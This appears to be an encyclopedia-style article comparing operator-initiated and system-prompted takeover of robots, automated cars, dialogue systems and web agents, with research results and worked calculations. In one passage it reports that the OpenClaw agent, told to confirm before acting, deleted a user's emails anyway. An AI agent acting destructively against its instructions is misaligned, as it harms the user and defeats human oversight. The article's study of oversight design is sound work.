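# Human takeover of automated systems: operator discretion or system prompts

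## Two ways to hand control to a human supervisor

Many automated systems carry out a task alone while a person, called the operator, supervises and can step in if the system fails. Examples include delivery robots, cars that steer themselves on motorways, telephone systems that talk to callers, and software agents that fill in web forms. A takeover occurs when control passes from the system to the operator during the task. In a discretionary design, the operator alone decides when to take over. In a prompted design, the system detects moments that need a person and issues a prompt, such as a message or a sound. The choice between the two designs depends on how well operators can notice trouble unaided and how well systems can detect their own failures, both of which are doubtful.

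Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) illustrate the choice with an experiment in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. A four-legged Spot robot explores an outdoor site with obstacles and constrained passages, planning its own route. An operator follows its progress on a map and can place a waypoint, a target the robot walks to before it resumes exploring. The robot also keeps sending pictures of objects it has detected, and the operator's second job is to accept or reject the label on each one from the keyboard.

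Suppose the robot stops in a narrow passage while the operator is busy with the pictures. In a session without alerts, the operator won't notice until the next glance at the map, which may come three seconds or a minute later. On the map, the stop looks much like a short pause. The operator then judges whether the robot is likely to free itself, and either waits or places a waypoint.

In a session with rule-based alerts, the software prompts the operator to intervene, with a generic message, once the robot has moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds. The operator turns from the pictures to the map and decides, as before, whether to wait or place a waypoint. This case differs from the earlier one only in how the operator's attention is drawn to the passage. The condition that makes a system issue a prompt is called its trigger. The trigger here is a fixed rule about distance and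 time, but in a further set of sessions the researchers replaced it with one they had trained on records of earlier missions.

### The stages of a takeover

At the start, the system acts alone, following its policy. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An action is anything the machine can do at that moment, such as turning left or clicking a button. The state is the full situation of the machine and its surroundings, and its sensors detect only part of it. A policy can also control when the machine asks for help. The trained trigger in the Spot experiment is a policy with two actions, 0 for continuing alone and 1 for requesting help.

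Trouble then begins without anyone deciding it, and it may have no clear starting moment. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of simulated tunnels, had to define this moment as the robot reaching a failure point chosen by the researchers and staying stuck there for 10 seconds. That definition works for a robot jammed in a narrow tunnel, but in another of the study's scenarios the robot never jams. At an intersection, it picks a long tunnel that it has already covered over a shorter one that it has not. It keeps driving, so an operator who is waiting for it to stop will see nothing wrong.

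Next, someone or something has to detect the trouble. Under discretion the operator must do this alone, whereas a prompting system relies first on its trigger. A prompt shortens the operator's search for trouble, but the operator must still notice the prompt, look at the scene and work out what has gone wrong.

Control then passes, usually because the operator takes it, but the change is seldom clean. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops a software agent, from takeover, in which the user goes on to work directly in the agent's environment. Both can leave actions half-finished. The system may abort at once or complete the current step, and its designers may also have to provide a way to roll back what it has just done. A car cannot pause in the middle of a bend, so in Great Britain *Transition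 demands* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act that did not take effect when the Act became law, treats the change of control as a period. The period begins when the vehicle demands that the person assume control, and the vehicle must keep driving safely and legally throughout it.

While in control, the operator decides what to do, but the amount of control varies widely. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) illustrates this range with a car that parks itself. The driver might only stop it until a group of children has passed. To keep the wheels off the soil around a tree, the driver might steer by hand for a while, or let the car steer but tell it to turn earlier. Placing a waypoint for a robot involves relatively little control, because the robot still does all the walking.

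The last stage is handback, the return of control to the system, and designers have given very different answers to who decides it:

- With Bytebot, a software agent that operates a desktop computer, the person decides, by clicking to release control. Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* warns that anyone who leaves the task page first will leave the task stuck in takeover.
- In the mathematical model of *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can seize control without the machine's agreement, but control goes back only when both sides agree.
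- *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) leaves the matter to a calculation. The system stops requesting help when ‖a_r − a_h‖² ≤ ε, where a_r is the action the robot would take, a_h is the person's action and ε is a small tolerance. In words, the person's turn ends once the robot would have done nearly the same thing.

Some takeovers have no handback because the person finishes the job. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) therefore counts a handback only if the agent acts again after the person's last action.

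### Three designs

Since a system can issue prompts and also leave the operator free to act without them, there are three designs to compare.

The first way is to leave the takeover decision entirely to the operator. In the tunnel study, participants watched the robot, received no alerts and placed a waypoint when they thought it necessary. Robot-learning papers call this arrangement human-gated. The term comes from interactive imitation learning, in which a policy learns from corrections a person makes while it is running. The person acts as the gate by judging each action the robot is about to take.

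In a prompt-only system, the operator may take over only when the system asks. Robot-learning papers call this design "robot-gated". *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning* describes the purpose of this design as relieving supervisors of continuous monitoring, so that a person can do other work or supervise several machines. The weakness is that nobody is in a position to start a takeover if the trigger fails.

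In the combined design, the system prompts the operator to take over, and the operator can also take over at their own discretion. Bytebot has a takeover button that the user can press at any point, and it also opens takeover mode when the agent sets its task to "needs help". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes the same combination in Operator, a web-browsing agent that the company has since folded into ChatGPT. Users could take over the browser at any time, and OpenAI trained the agent to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, applies the same design to cars. According to the summary carried by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the driver can override the system at any time, while the system can demand that the driver take over and can stop the car if the driver does not respond properly. The Spot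 sessions with alerts also combined the two in effect, since the researchers told participants to supervise naturally and prescribed no strategy.

A designer can make a person responsible for noticing some problems but not others, as in cars at Level 3 of the industry's scale, which drive themselves while a person stands by. FAME's glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the definition from the standards body SAE International (DDT stands for "dynamic driving task"). The person must be receptive to requests to intervene and to evident failures in the vehicle. Under this definition, the person has to react to a burst tyre without waiting for a message, but doesn't have to discover a fault that shows up only in the sensor data.

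Driving research distinguishes between system-initiated and driver-initiated takeovers. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) noted that existing studies had mostly examined the system-initiated kind. Research on remotely operated robots uses the terms human-initiative and mixed-initiative control. In the mixed-initiative system built by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin and described in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), software could change the robot's level of autonomy itself rather than just prompt the operator to do so. The operator and the software could therefore conflict over control, which Chiou and colleagues named as a major challenge for such designs. A system that only issues prompts avoids this conflict because the person makes the final decision.

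In principle, the combined design has all the advantages of the other two. In practice, keeping them depends on whether the operator continues to watch for problems despite knowing that the system will usually prompt them.

### Approval requests and emergency stops

A prompt here means a request for a person to take control. An approval request is a request only for permission, for an action that the machine has already chosen and will carry out itself, and it blocks the system until the answer arrives. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a typical case, in which the agent pauses for confirmation before a step that would be hard to undo or would commit the user financially or legally. If nobody answers, the task stays paused, but a moving car whose driver doesn't answer a prompt keeps going, at least for a time, towards whatever set off the prompt.

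Products often contain both, along with other controls that are easy to confuse with them. OpenAI listed user confirmations, takeover and a "watch mode" as separate controls for Operator, with watch mode requiring the user's close supervision on sensitive sites such as email. An agent also doesn't always stop when it asks a question. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, that agent may ask for feedback and in some cases continue without it. *Calm Agent* (2026), which deals with people whose main attention is elsewhere, distinguishes clarifications, requests for decisions and unsolicited suggestions by the kind of attention each requires.

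Unlike a takeover, an emergency stop ends the machine's activity without putting a person in charge of the task. The tunnel simulator had a separate panel for shutting down a robot in an emergency, apart from the map on which operators placed waypoints. Herrmann explains that this separation matters because restarting after a stop can be slow and costly, so people hesitate to use it and let a doubtful process continue. Herrmann also gives the example of the brake assistant in trucks. Some drivers switch it off to avoid needless braking when cars cut in from a slip road, then forget to switch it on again. A control that suspended the assistant for a set time and then restored it automatically would let them avoid the needless braking without the risk of leaving the assistant off.

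### Hits, misses and false alarms

At any moment, the task may or may not need a takeover, and the system may or may not issue a prompt, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The task needs a takeover | The task needs no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **The system issues a prompt** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The system issues no prompt** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of needed takeovers that bring a prompt, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful moments that bring a prompt, or false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most prompts can be false, because trouble is usually rare. In a hypothetical mission of 1,000 short intervals, 20 of which need a takeover, a trigger with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate produces 18 hits and 49 false alarms. Only about one prompt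 in four is then correct, and the operator's experience of the system depends mainly on that ratio.

The table's columns are harder to fill in than its rows, because a log file records whether a prompt came, but someone has to judge whether the task needed one. When Jiang and colleagues trained their trigger, they judged some prompts by what happened when nobody answered. They counted a prompt as unnecessary if the robot made progress anyway and as appropriate if it stayed stuck. This method fails once the operator steps in, because nobody then sees what the robot would have done without help. In simulation, they got around this by replaying 40 robot states twice, once with human help and once without, which is impossible on a real road or telephone call.

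The consequences of a miss depend on the design. In a combined design, the operator may still notice the problem and act. With prompts only, the problem continues until the system detects it or something breaks. With discretion only, the table does not apply, and the question is whether the operator steps in at the right moments.

The table also doesn't show how demanding supervision is for the person. Researchers commonly measure this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire in which people rate the workload of a task. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed, and a higher score means a heavier load. Participants in the Spot experiment filled it in after each ten-minute session.

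### What a late takeover costs

The evidence on takeovers comes from four settings, and lateness means something different in each.

For robots, delay often only wastes time. An exploring robot that stalls for one minute of a ten-minute mission loses a tenth of its work. But sometimes a delay does little harm for several minutes and then ends with the robot destroyed. On 15 January 2026, a train in Miami struck a food delivery robot that had stalled on a level crossing. A witness told Fox Business, in *SEE IT* (2026), that a courier nearby had contacted the robot's owner, Coco Robotics, and that the train came within minutes. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* reports that the robot had been there for at least 15 minutes and that the company blamed a rare hardware failure. A remote operator may have been unable to steer a robot with such a fault.

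Drivers of automated vehicles have much less time to take over, and a late takeover can cause a collision. Researchers compare the takeover time, from the prompt to the driver's first deliberate control input, with the time budget, from the prompt to when the system can no longer handle the situation. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes fitting the budget to the driver and the situation, partly to reduce crash risk. Regulators have also tried to limit the harm from late takeovers. The British provision requires a vehicle to deal safely with a person who fails to take over by the end of the transition period.

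In spoken dialogue, the system is typically a telephone service that recognises a caller's words and chooses a reply, and the operator is a human agent who can join the call. A delay is unlikely to hurt anyone, but each misunderstood turn makes the caller repeat or rephrase, and the operator can't take over once the caller hangs up.

Software agents act quickly and often on live accounts, so the operator may step in only after the harm is done. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to a full email inbox after trying it on a small test one. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. Yue noticed while this was happening but could not stop the agent from a phone and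 had to run to the computer it was working on.

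## The case for leaving the decision to the operator

An operator usually knows things about a task that the machine does not, including what result they want. They can often tell that something is about to go wrong while every sensor reading still looks normal. A prompted design uses this knowledge only when the system issues a prompt, so a failure that the trigger misses can go unnoticed until its effects appear. Supporters of the discretionary design conclude that the operator should decide when to take over.

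*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives an example of such foresight. A household robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Nothing has failed yet, but a person is likely to step in because they predict a collision and know the jar would break. If the jar were plastic, the same person might let the robot carry on. A rule like the one in the Spot experiment, which applies only once the robot has stopped moving, would miss the danger in both cases.

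Software agents can also go wrong without meeting any obstacle. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes how an agent that drifts from the user's goal can alter data and delete files, and how a small mistake can spread quickly because agents act across many systems at once. Watching the agent in real time helps users notice such failures, though this too has limits.

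### How a robot learns from takeovers

Much of the technical case for discretion comes from interactive imitation learning, in which the operator's corrections also train the policy. The simplest way to train a policy from a person is behavioural cloning, which copies recorded demonstrations. A cloned policy's small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. DAgger reduces this problem by collecting the person's preferred actions in situations the policy itself reaches. During this collection, a weighted coin toss at each time step determines whether the machine carries out the person's action or the policy's.

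Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this way of sharing control spoils the corrections. A driver who turns the wheel and gets a response only some of the time experiences something like a delay in the steering, and may over-correct. Their alternative, human-gated DAgger, gives the person sole control from takeover to handback. It works as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and behavioural cloning produces a first policy.
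2. The policy drives while the person watches.
3. When the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take control and steer it back to safety.
4. The system records the person's actions during this recovery, then the person hands control back.
5. After a batch of drives, the system adds the recorded corrections to its training data and trains a new policy, which starts again at step 2.

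The rule for who acts at time t is

π(x_t) = g(x_t) π_H(x_t) + (1 − g(x_t)) π_N(o_t),

where π_H is the person's way of acting and π_N is the policy. The gate g equals 1 if the person judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. The person responds to the full state x_t, whereas the policy receives only an observation o_t of it. Kelly and colleagues wrote the formula this way because a human expert has many sources of information that the policy lacks.

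They tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, which the policy had to weave between. Behavioural cloning on 10,000 recorded actions gave all three methods the same starting policy. Each method then received up to 10,000 more actions over five rounds of training. In the trials with a real car the obstacles existed only in simulation, and a safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout. A second driver could take over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and hand back control by pressing a button. Kelly and colleagues report these results for the trained policies on the real car:

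| Training method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These are small numbers from five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues warn that they have limited statistical significance. In the simulated trials, the human-gated policy also learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the coin toss gave the policy more control.

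However, DAgger switches control at random rather than prompting the driver to take over. The experiment therefore supports giving people uninterrupted control once they have taken over, but it doesn't test whether they choose the moment better than a system would. A system that prompted the driver and then left them in charge until handback would have much of the same advantage.

The same study also shows how a trigger might fail silently. Its policy was an ensemble, several networks trained for the same task, and the researchers measured "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs disagreed. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these readings to get a threshold. In simulation, the policy had about 7.5 collisions per kilometre when started in states above the threshold and 0.6 when started in states below it.

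The threshold therefore separates riskier states from safer ones, and human takeovers supplied the data needed to set it. But a trigger based on it would have issued no prompt at the start of the drives that produced those 0.6 collisions per kilometre. Networks with similar training can output the same wrong action, and doubt is then low.

Kelly and colleagues say that their method, which relies on operator discretion, does not suit tasks in which the person cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

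### What the operator's silence means

Human-gated DAgger learns only from the periods when the person is in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argued in *Expert Intervention Learning* that this wastes information, because operators who choose not to intervene have judged the policy's behaviour good enough, even if they would have acted differently.

Their method sorts a drive into different kinds of evidence. It treats the policy's actions as acceptable until shortly before the takeover. It treats the last few actions before the takeover as bad, and in the experiments with a small car this meant the last 15 steps, or about three metres. Finally, it treats the operator's own actions as examples to copy. The system learns a cost for each action a in each state s, subject to these conditions:

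- cost(s, a) ≤ B for the actions that the operator allowed
- cost(s, a) > B for the actions just before the takeover
- cost(s, a_h) < cost(s, a′) whenever the operator chose a_h over an alternative a′

B is a fixed boundary between acceptable and bad. The policy always picks the action with the lowest cost, so it learns both to recover from trouble and to avoid it.

Spencer and colleagues show why the second lesson matters with an example in which a robot can turn left or right. Turning left always leads to a bad state, where the operator takes over and demonstrates the way out. A robot that learns only from the demonstration can copy the recovery perfectly and still turn left every time, so the operator has to keep intervening.

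The researchers also compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn. Human-gated DAgger needed less data to learn to avoid collisions, with 223 steps of human control and 560 steps overall, against 311 and 1,120 for the new method. But its final policy weaved because most of its training examples were abrupt recoveries. On the researchers' measure of jerky steering, it scored 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver.

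The timing of interventions affected how well the policy learned. In simulations where software stood in for the expert, intervening too readily kept the policy from reaching the varied states it needed to learn from, while intervening rarely gave it too little correction. In a separate driving game, the software expert judged similar-looking states inconsistently, which limited what the policy could learn. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human might have the same effect.

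Korkmaz and Bıyık went further and modelled the decision to intervene itself. In their model, a person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if the improvement is worth the effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, a_h is the person's action and a_r is the robot's. E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, because they must decide before seeing it act. The effort of stepping in is c, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability.

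In the jar example, suppose the person's own action has a value of 2 and the effort of intervening is 1, for a net value of 1. If the jar is glass, the robot's expected action might have a value of only 0.5. Intervening is then better by 0.5, and the chance of a takeover is 69%. If the jar is plastic, the robot's expected action might have a value of 1.5, and the chance falls to 31%.

Korkmaz and Bıyık used this model to train a robot arm to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. In each round, a person supervised three attempts and could take over at any time. After four rounds the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while other imitation methods improved little. The researchers also ran simulations, but these favoured their method because the simulated people followed the same model of intervention that it uses.

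In a further study with ten participants, the model predicted takeovers better than either a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. However, it uses only the current state, so it can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will fail in a recoverable way. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

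Both methods depend on the operator paying attention. An operator who is looking elsewhere won't intervene, and the system would then learn that a bad action was acceptable. Since people miss trouble when nobody prompts them, a lack of intervention is weaker evidence of approval outside the laboratory than in a short session with an attentive expert.

### Why people interrupt web agents

Robot operators and designers usually agree on what counts as failure, such as a collision, but success on the web often depends on what a particular user wants. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* studied this with 20 people, who each completed 20 tasks with an agent's help. Ten were standard, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten themselves.

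The agent was a browser extension running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over at any time. Users saw every step in advance, which probably made problems easier to notice than with an agent working in the background.

The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks, with 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. The human total is doubtful, though, because the paper's averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per self-chosen task would make only about 500.

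The researchers identified three reasons for intervening from participants' comments and annotations. One was to correct errors, as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or repeated the same useless action. Another was to help with parts of the web that the agent handled badly, including drop-down menus, CAPTCHAs and pages that failed to load. The researchers also included in this second group users who stopped the agent to prevent a mistake, especially one they could not undo.

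The remaining reason, a mismatch with the user's preferences, best supports the discretionary design. Sometimes the agent ignored a stated requirement, such as a $100 price limit for shoes, which a better agent could catch by checking its work against the instructions. In other cases the user had never stated the preference. Someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might not mention a brand until they saw it choosing the wrong one. The agent's choice was then a reasonable reading of the request, and nothing in its instructions or on the page marked it as a mistake.

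More capable agents should make fewer errors and cope better with awkward websites, but they will still lack information about preferences the user hasn't stated. They could ask about the brand before starting, but a purchase has many other details, such as size, seller and delivery date, and asking about all of them would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. A user who watches the agent can respond only to the details that matter to them.

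People also differed in how they supervised. The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, when they did so and whether they handed control back. They then used a clustering algorithm, set to find four groups:

| Style | When the person intervened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late in the task | The person tended to keep control and finish the task |
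| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | Control passed back and forth |
| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent completed most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person consistently handed control back |

With only 20 participants, the groups are small, and other studies might divide people differently. Still, a trigger with one fixed setting would probably prompt some of these users too often and others too rarely. Discretion lets each person set their own level of involvement, though a hands-off user may provide almost no supervision.

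Usage figures suggest that people move towards discretion as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints data from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, but experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users seem to give the agent more freedom and step in when they see a reason to. The figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments. Anthropic concluded that effective oversight will also need new monitoring infrastructure and new ways for people and agents to manage risk together.

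### Predicting when people will step in

If people's takeovers follow patterns, a system might learn to predict them and prompt the user at those moments. The CowCorpus researchers tried this by training language models to look at the task so far, the current web page and the agent's next action, and then either prompt the user or let the agent continue. They trained the models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251, and people had intervened at 37 of the test steps. The researchers left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict.

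They scored the predictions partly by timing, using this formula:

PTS = σ(I − α Σ d_i²) / σ(1), with α = 0.2

PTS stands for "Perfect Timing Score". I is 1 if the model prompts at the step where the person intervened and 0 if it doesn't. Each false alarm before that step adds a penalty based on d_i, the number of steps it was early. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result positive, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1. If the model also prompts once three steps too early, the score drops to 0.42. By this formula a model that never prompts would score 0.68, but the paper gives it 0, so the researchers must have applied another rule to that case.

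The table below shows the main results. The hits, misses and false alarms follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Steps classified correctly | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prompt | 0 | 37 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always prompt | 37 | 0 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 29 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 25 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
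| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 21 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 29 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma model had the best timing score, but it classified no more steps correctly than a system that never prompts. It missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and half of its prompts were false alarms. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% is relative to the untrained versions of the same models. Untrained Gemma prompted at almost nine steps in ten, so most of its gain came from prompting less often. The three commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

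The models generally predicted users better when trained on others with the same supervision style. The exception was the takeover group, which had only 11 interventions to learn from. A model trained on the hands-on group predicted takeover users better than one trained on the takeover group.

The researchers then built the predictions into a web agent called PlowPilot and tested it with users. They invited the original 20 participants back, but only four came, so they recruited 12 new people. All 16 rated the agent on six questions, including how much control they felt they had and whether the agent saved time. Their ratings were on average 36.8% better than the original participants' ratings of the earlier agent. The first version of the paper reported 26.5%, and the revised abstract still does.

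This is encouraging for prompted designs, but the comparison has weaknesses. Most of the people rating the new agent had never used the old one. The old agent also showed every step for approval, whereas PlowPilot prompted only at selected moments. Users may have liked being interrupted less often, whatever the timing. Comparing PlowPilot with an agent that prompted equally often but at random would have tested this. The ratings also don't measure whether the agent completed more tasks correctly.

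Even a perfect predictor of this kind would learn when people intervened, rather than when they needed to. The adaptive mechanism in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning* has the same limitation, because it learns to copy when the human chooses to intervene. If people in the training data missed a problem, the system learns that no prompt was needed.

### Intervenability as a design requirement

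For discretion to work, operators need the means to intervene as well as permission. Herrmann argues that designers should treat "intervenability" as a requirement and build interfaces to support it. Such an interface helps people see what the system is doing and how they could intervene, and lets them start and end an intervention quickly. It makes clear who is in control at each moment. It also lets people undo the effects of an intervention and records what they did so that they can discuss it later.

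An intervention in this sense is temporary. Herrmann compares it to turning a knob on an office coffee machine to get more water in one cup. The next person still gets the usual amount. If nearly everyone turns the knob, somebody should change the standard setting.

Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they require. The lowest three are the driver's options with the self-parking car: stopping it briefly, steering by hand, and telling it to turn earlier. The higher levels involve experiments, delayed effects, and several processes that influence one another.

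Some of Herrmann's examples involve no failure. A passenger might slow an automated car to enjoy the scenery. A plant operator might keep a spare pump ready and ignore a warning that the current one needs replacing, to find out how reliable the warnings are. A trigger that detects trouble would not prompt either person, because their reasons for intervening have nothing to do with trouble. This is a good argument for always giving the operator a way to take over, but a design that also prompts the operator would provide that too.

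Workplaces can also discourage people from using the controls they have. Employees may not dare to reject a maintenance request from an AI system unless their organisation supports such decisions. Herrmann therefore wants managers to specify who may intervene and to encourage staff to do so.

This proposal has no experimental support so far. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and acknowledges that no complete interface of this kind exists to test. Experiments would also be difficult, since the situations that call for intervention are rare and hard to reproduce.

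Herrmann thinks people should need to monitor an automated system only at particular times. Someone responsible for several automated processes can't follow them all closely, and if users had to intervene routinely, it would be better to change or replace the system. But an operator who watches only some of the time needs a way to know when to look, and a design that relies only on the operator's discretion doesn't provide one.

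## The case for prompting the operator

At a Japanese railway station, the operator of a humanoid robot paid no attention to its conversations with passengers unless the robot requested help. Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues describe this trial, first reported in 2008, in *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*. The robot, Robovie, approached passengers, greeted them and gave directions to 38 nearby places. Its main weakness was speech recognition. This had been over 90% accurate in laboratory noise, but at the station it got only 334 of 1,571 utterances right.

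The robot requested help by turning a sphere on the operator's screen red. Its trigger was a set of fixed rules, which applied when:

- a motor overloaded, or a touch sensor kept reacting for more than five seconds
- the speech recogniser picked up a complaint, such as "That's not right"
- the robot offered directions twice and heard no answer
- the robot went through more than ten behaviours without giving directions
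- the robot offered directions three or more times in a row

The last three rules were included because dissatisfied visitors usually walk away without complaining. After a prompt, the operator listened through the robot's microphone, watched through six ceiling cameras and chose the robot's next behaviour from a menu. A passenger could still get directions to the bus stop after the recogniser had twice failed to recognise their speech. Control returned to the robot at the end of the conversation.

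During the six-day trial, the robot worked alone in some time slots and had an operator on call in others. It gave correct directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors when alone and to 68.1% of 91 visitors when the operator was on call. Visitors also rated the assisted robot as more natural and better at explaining and understanding, but no safer.

Shiomi's team counted 85 moments that needed the operator, defined as those when a visitor looked at the robot in silence for 10 seconds after it had spoken, or asked for directions twice. The trigger prompted the operator before the conversation ended in 72 of them (84.7%), but within 10 seconds in only 32. Many visitors left before the operator took over, which caused most of the remaining failures.

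The 84.7% figure probably overstates the trigger's performance, because the definition of need resembles the trigger's own rules about silence and repetition. When the recogniser misheard a destination, the robot could give wrong directions without prompting the operator. If the visitor then walked off, the moment didn't count as a need. The false-alarm rate of 4.7% (23 prompts in 490 moments that needed no operator) is also hard to interpret, because with only 91 visitors, nobody was probably near the robot in most of those moments.

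The operator controlled the robot for 3.2 hours (11,527 of 45,900 seconds), or 25% of the time. Watching throughout would have taken nearly 13 hours. However, the robot had nobody to talk to for more than half of that time, and during conversations the operator was in control 57% of the time.

The trial had no sessions in which an operator watched continuously, so it can't show whether prompts produced better results than discretion would have. Shiomi and colleagues expected the robot to do better if the operator controlled it from the start of each conversation, though this would take more of the operator's time.

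Conversational software has improved greatly since then. *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) asks whether such robots still need operators. It concludes that people are still better at handling complex requests and showing empathy, but it supports this with studies from 2020 to 2023, which do not cover current language models.

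### One operator for several conversations

The time that prompts save is most valuable when the operator can spend it on another machine. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008) described a system in which one person ran up to four conversational robots. In *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*, Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021) wrote that, in what they call an extremely simple scenario, automating 80% of a dialogue service would let one operator serve five customers at a time.

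Their prototype is a listener for people who want to talk, such as older people living in care homes. It responds with short acknowledgements, repeats key words and asks questions. Once a minute, the software decides whether a conversation needs the operator, using three checks in order of priority:

1. Has the user been silent for longer than a set time, which was 10 seconds in the pilot?
2. Were more than half of the system's replies in the past minute inappropriate?
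3. Does the user seem to have lost interest?

Trained models make the second and third judgements, with accuracies of 68.4% and 70.0%. If the operator is busy, the system is designed to keep chatting until they are free. The researchers piloted the prototype with three users at a time.

The claim about five customers is correct as an average, since five conversations that each need the operator 20% of the time add up to one full-time job. But the requests won't arrive one after another. If each conversation needs help independently of the others, the operator would be idle 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and needed in exactly one conversation 41% of the time (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). The operator would be overloaded the remaining 26% of the time, with two or more conversations needing help at once.

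The overlap looks worse to a user who needs help, because what matters then is whether any of the others needs it too:

| Conversations per operator | Share of the operator's time needed | Chance that two or more need help at once | Chance that a user needing help has competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 18% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 26% | 59% |

Several robots may also need help at once, since a train brings many passengers at the same time and a software fault can affect every robot that runs the same program. The station robot was also far from 80% automated. The operator was in control for 57% of conversation time, so two such robots with constant visitors would have needed more than one full-time operator.

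Sakai and colleagues tested a smaller version of the idea at an aquarium near Osaka in November 2021. One operator served two booths, where robots asked visitors what they had liked and the operator then recommended a souvenir. The operator's part took about 81 seconds of a six-minute conversation, close to Kawahara's 20%. When both booths were occupied, an operator who had finished at one started the recommendation at the other in 148 of 194 cases. Network faults caused some of the failures, and in others the operator couldn't switch quickly enough. The robots could then make the recommendation themselves, so the conversation could continue, though the service was less personal.

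To find how many booths one person could serve, Sakai's team suggest the Erlang C formula, which comes from the planning of telephone exchanges. For a single operator, it gives

average wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where S is the average length of an intervention and ρ is the share of the operator's time that requests take up. With three of Kawahara's conversations, ρ is 0.6 and the average wait is 1.5 times the length of an intervention. With four it is 4 times that length, and with five the formula gives no finite answer. It overstates the wait for such small groups, because it assumes a large pool of callers, whereas a conversation that is already waiting can't make a second request. Still, an operator needs some idle time if users are to get help promptly.

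### Watching several robots

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculate it by dividing activity time, which is how long a robot keeps working after an instruction, by interaction time, which is how long the person spends on the robot. A robot that needs one minute of attention in every five therefore allows a fan-out of five. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more accurate model than the usual ones, which depend on how long an operator can neglect a robot.

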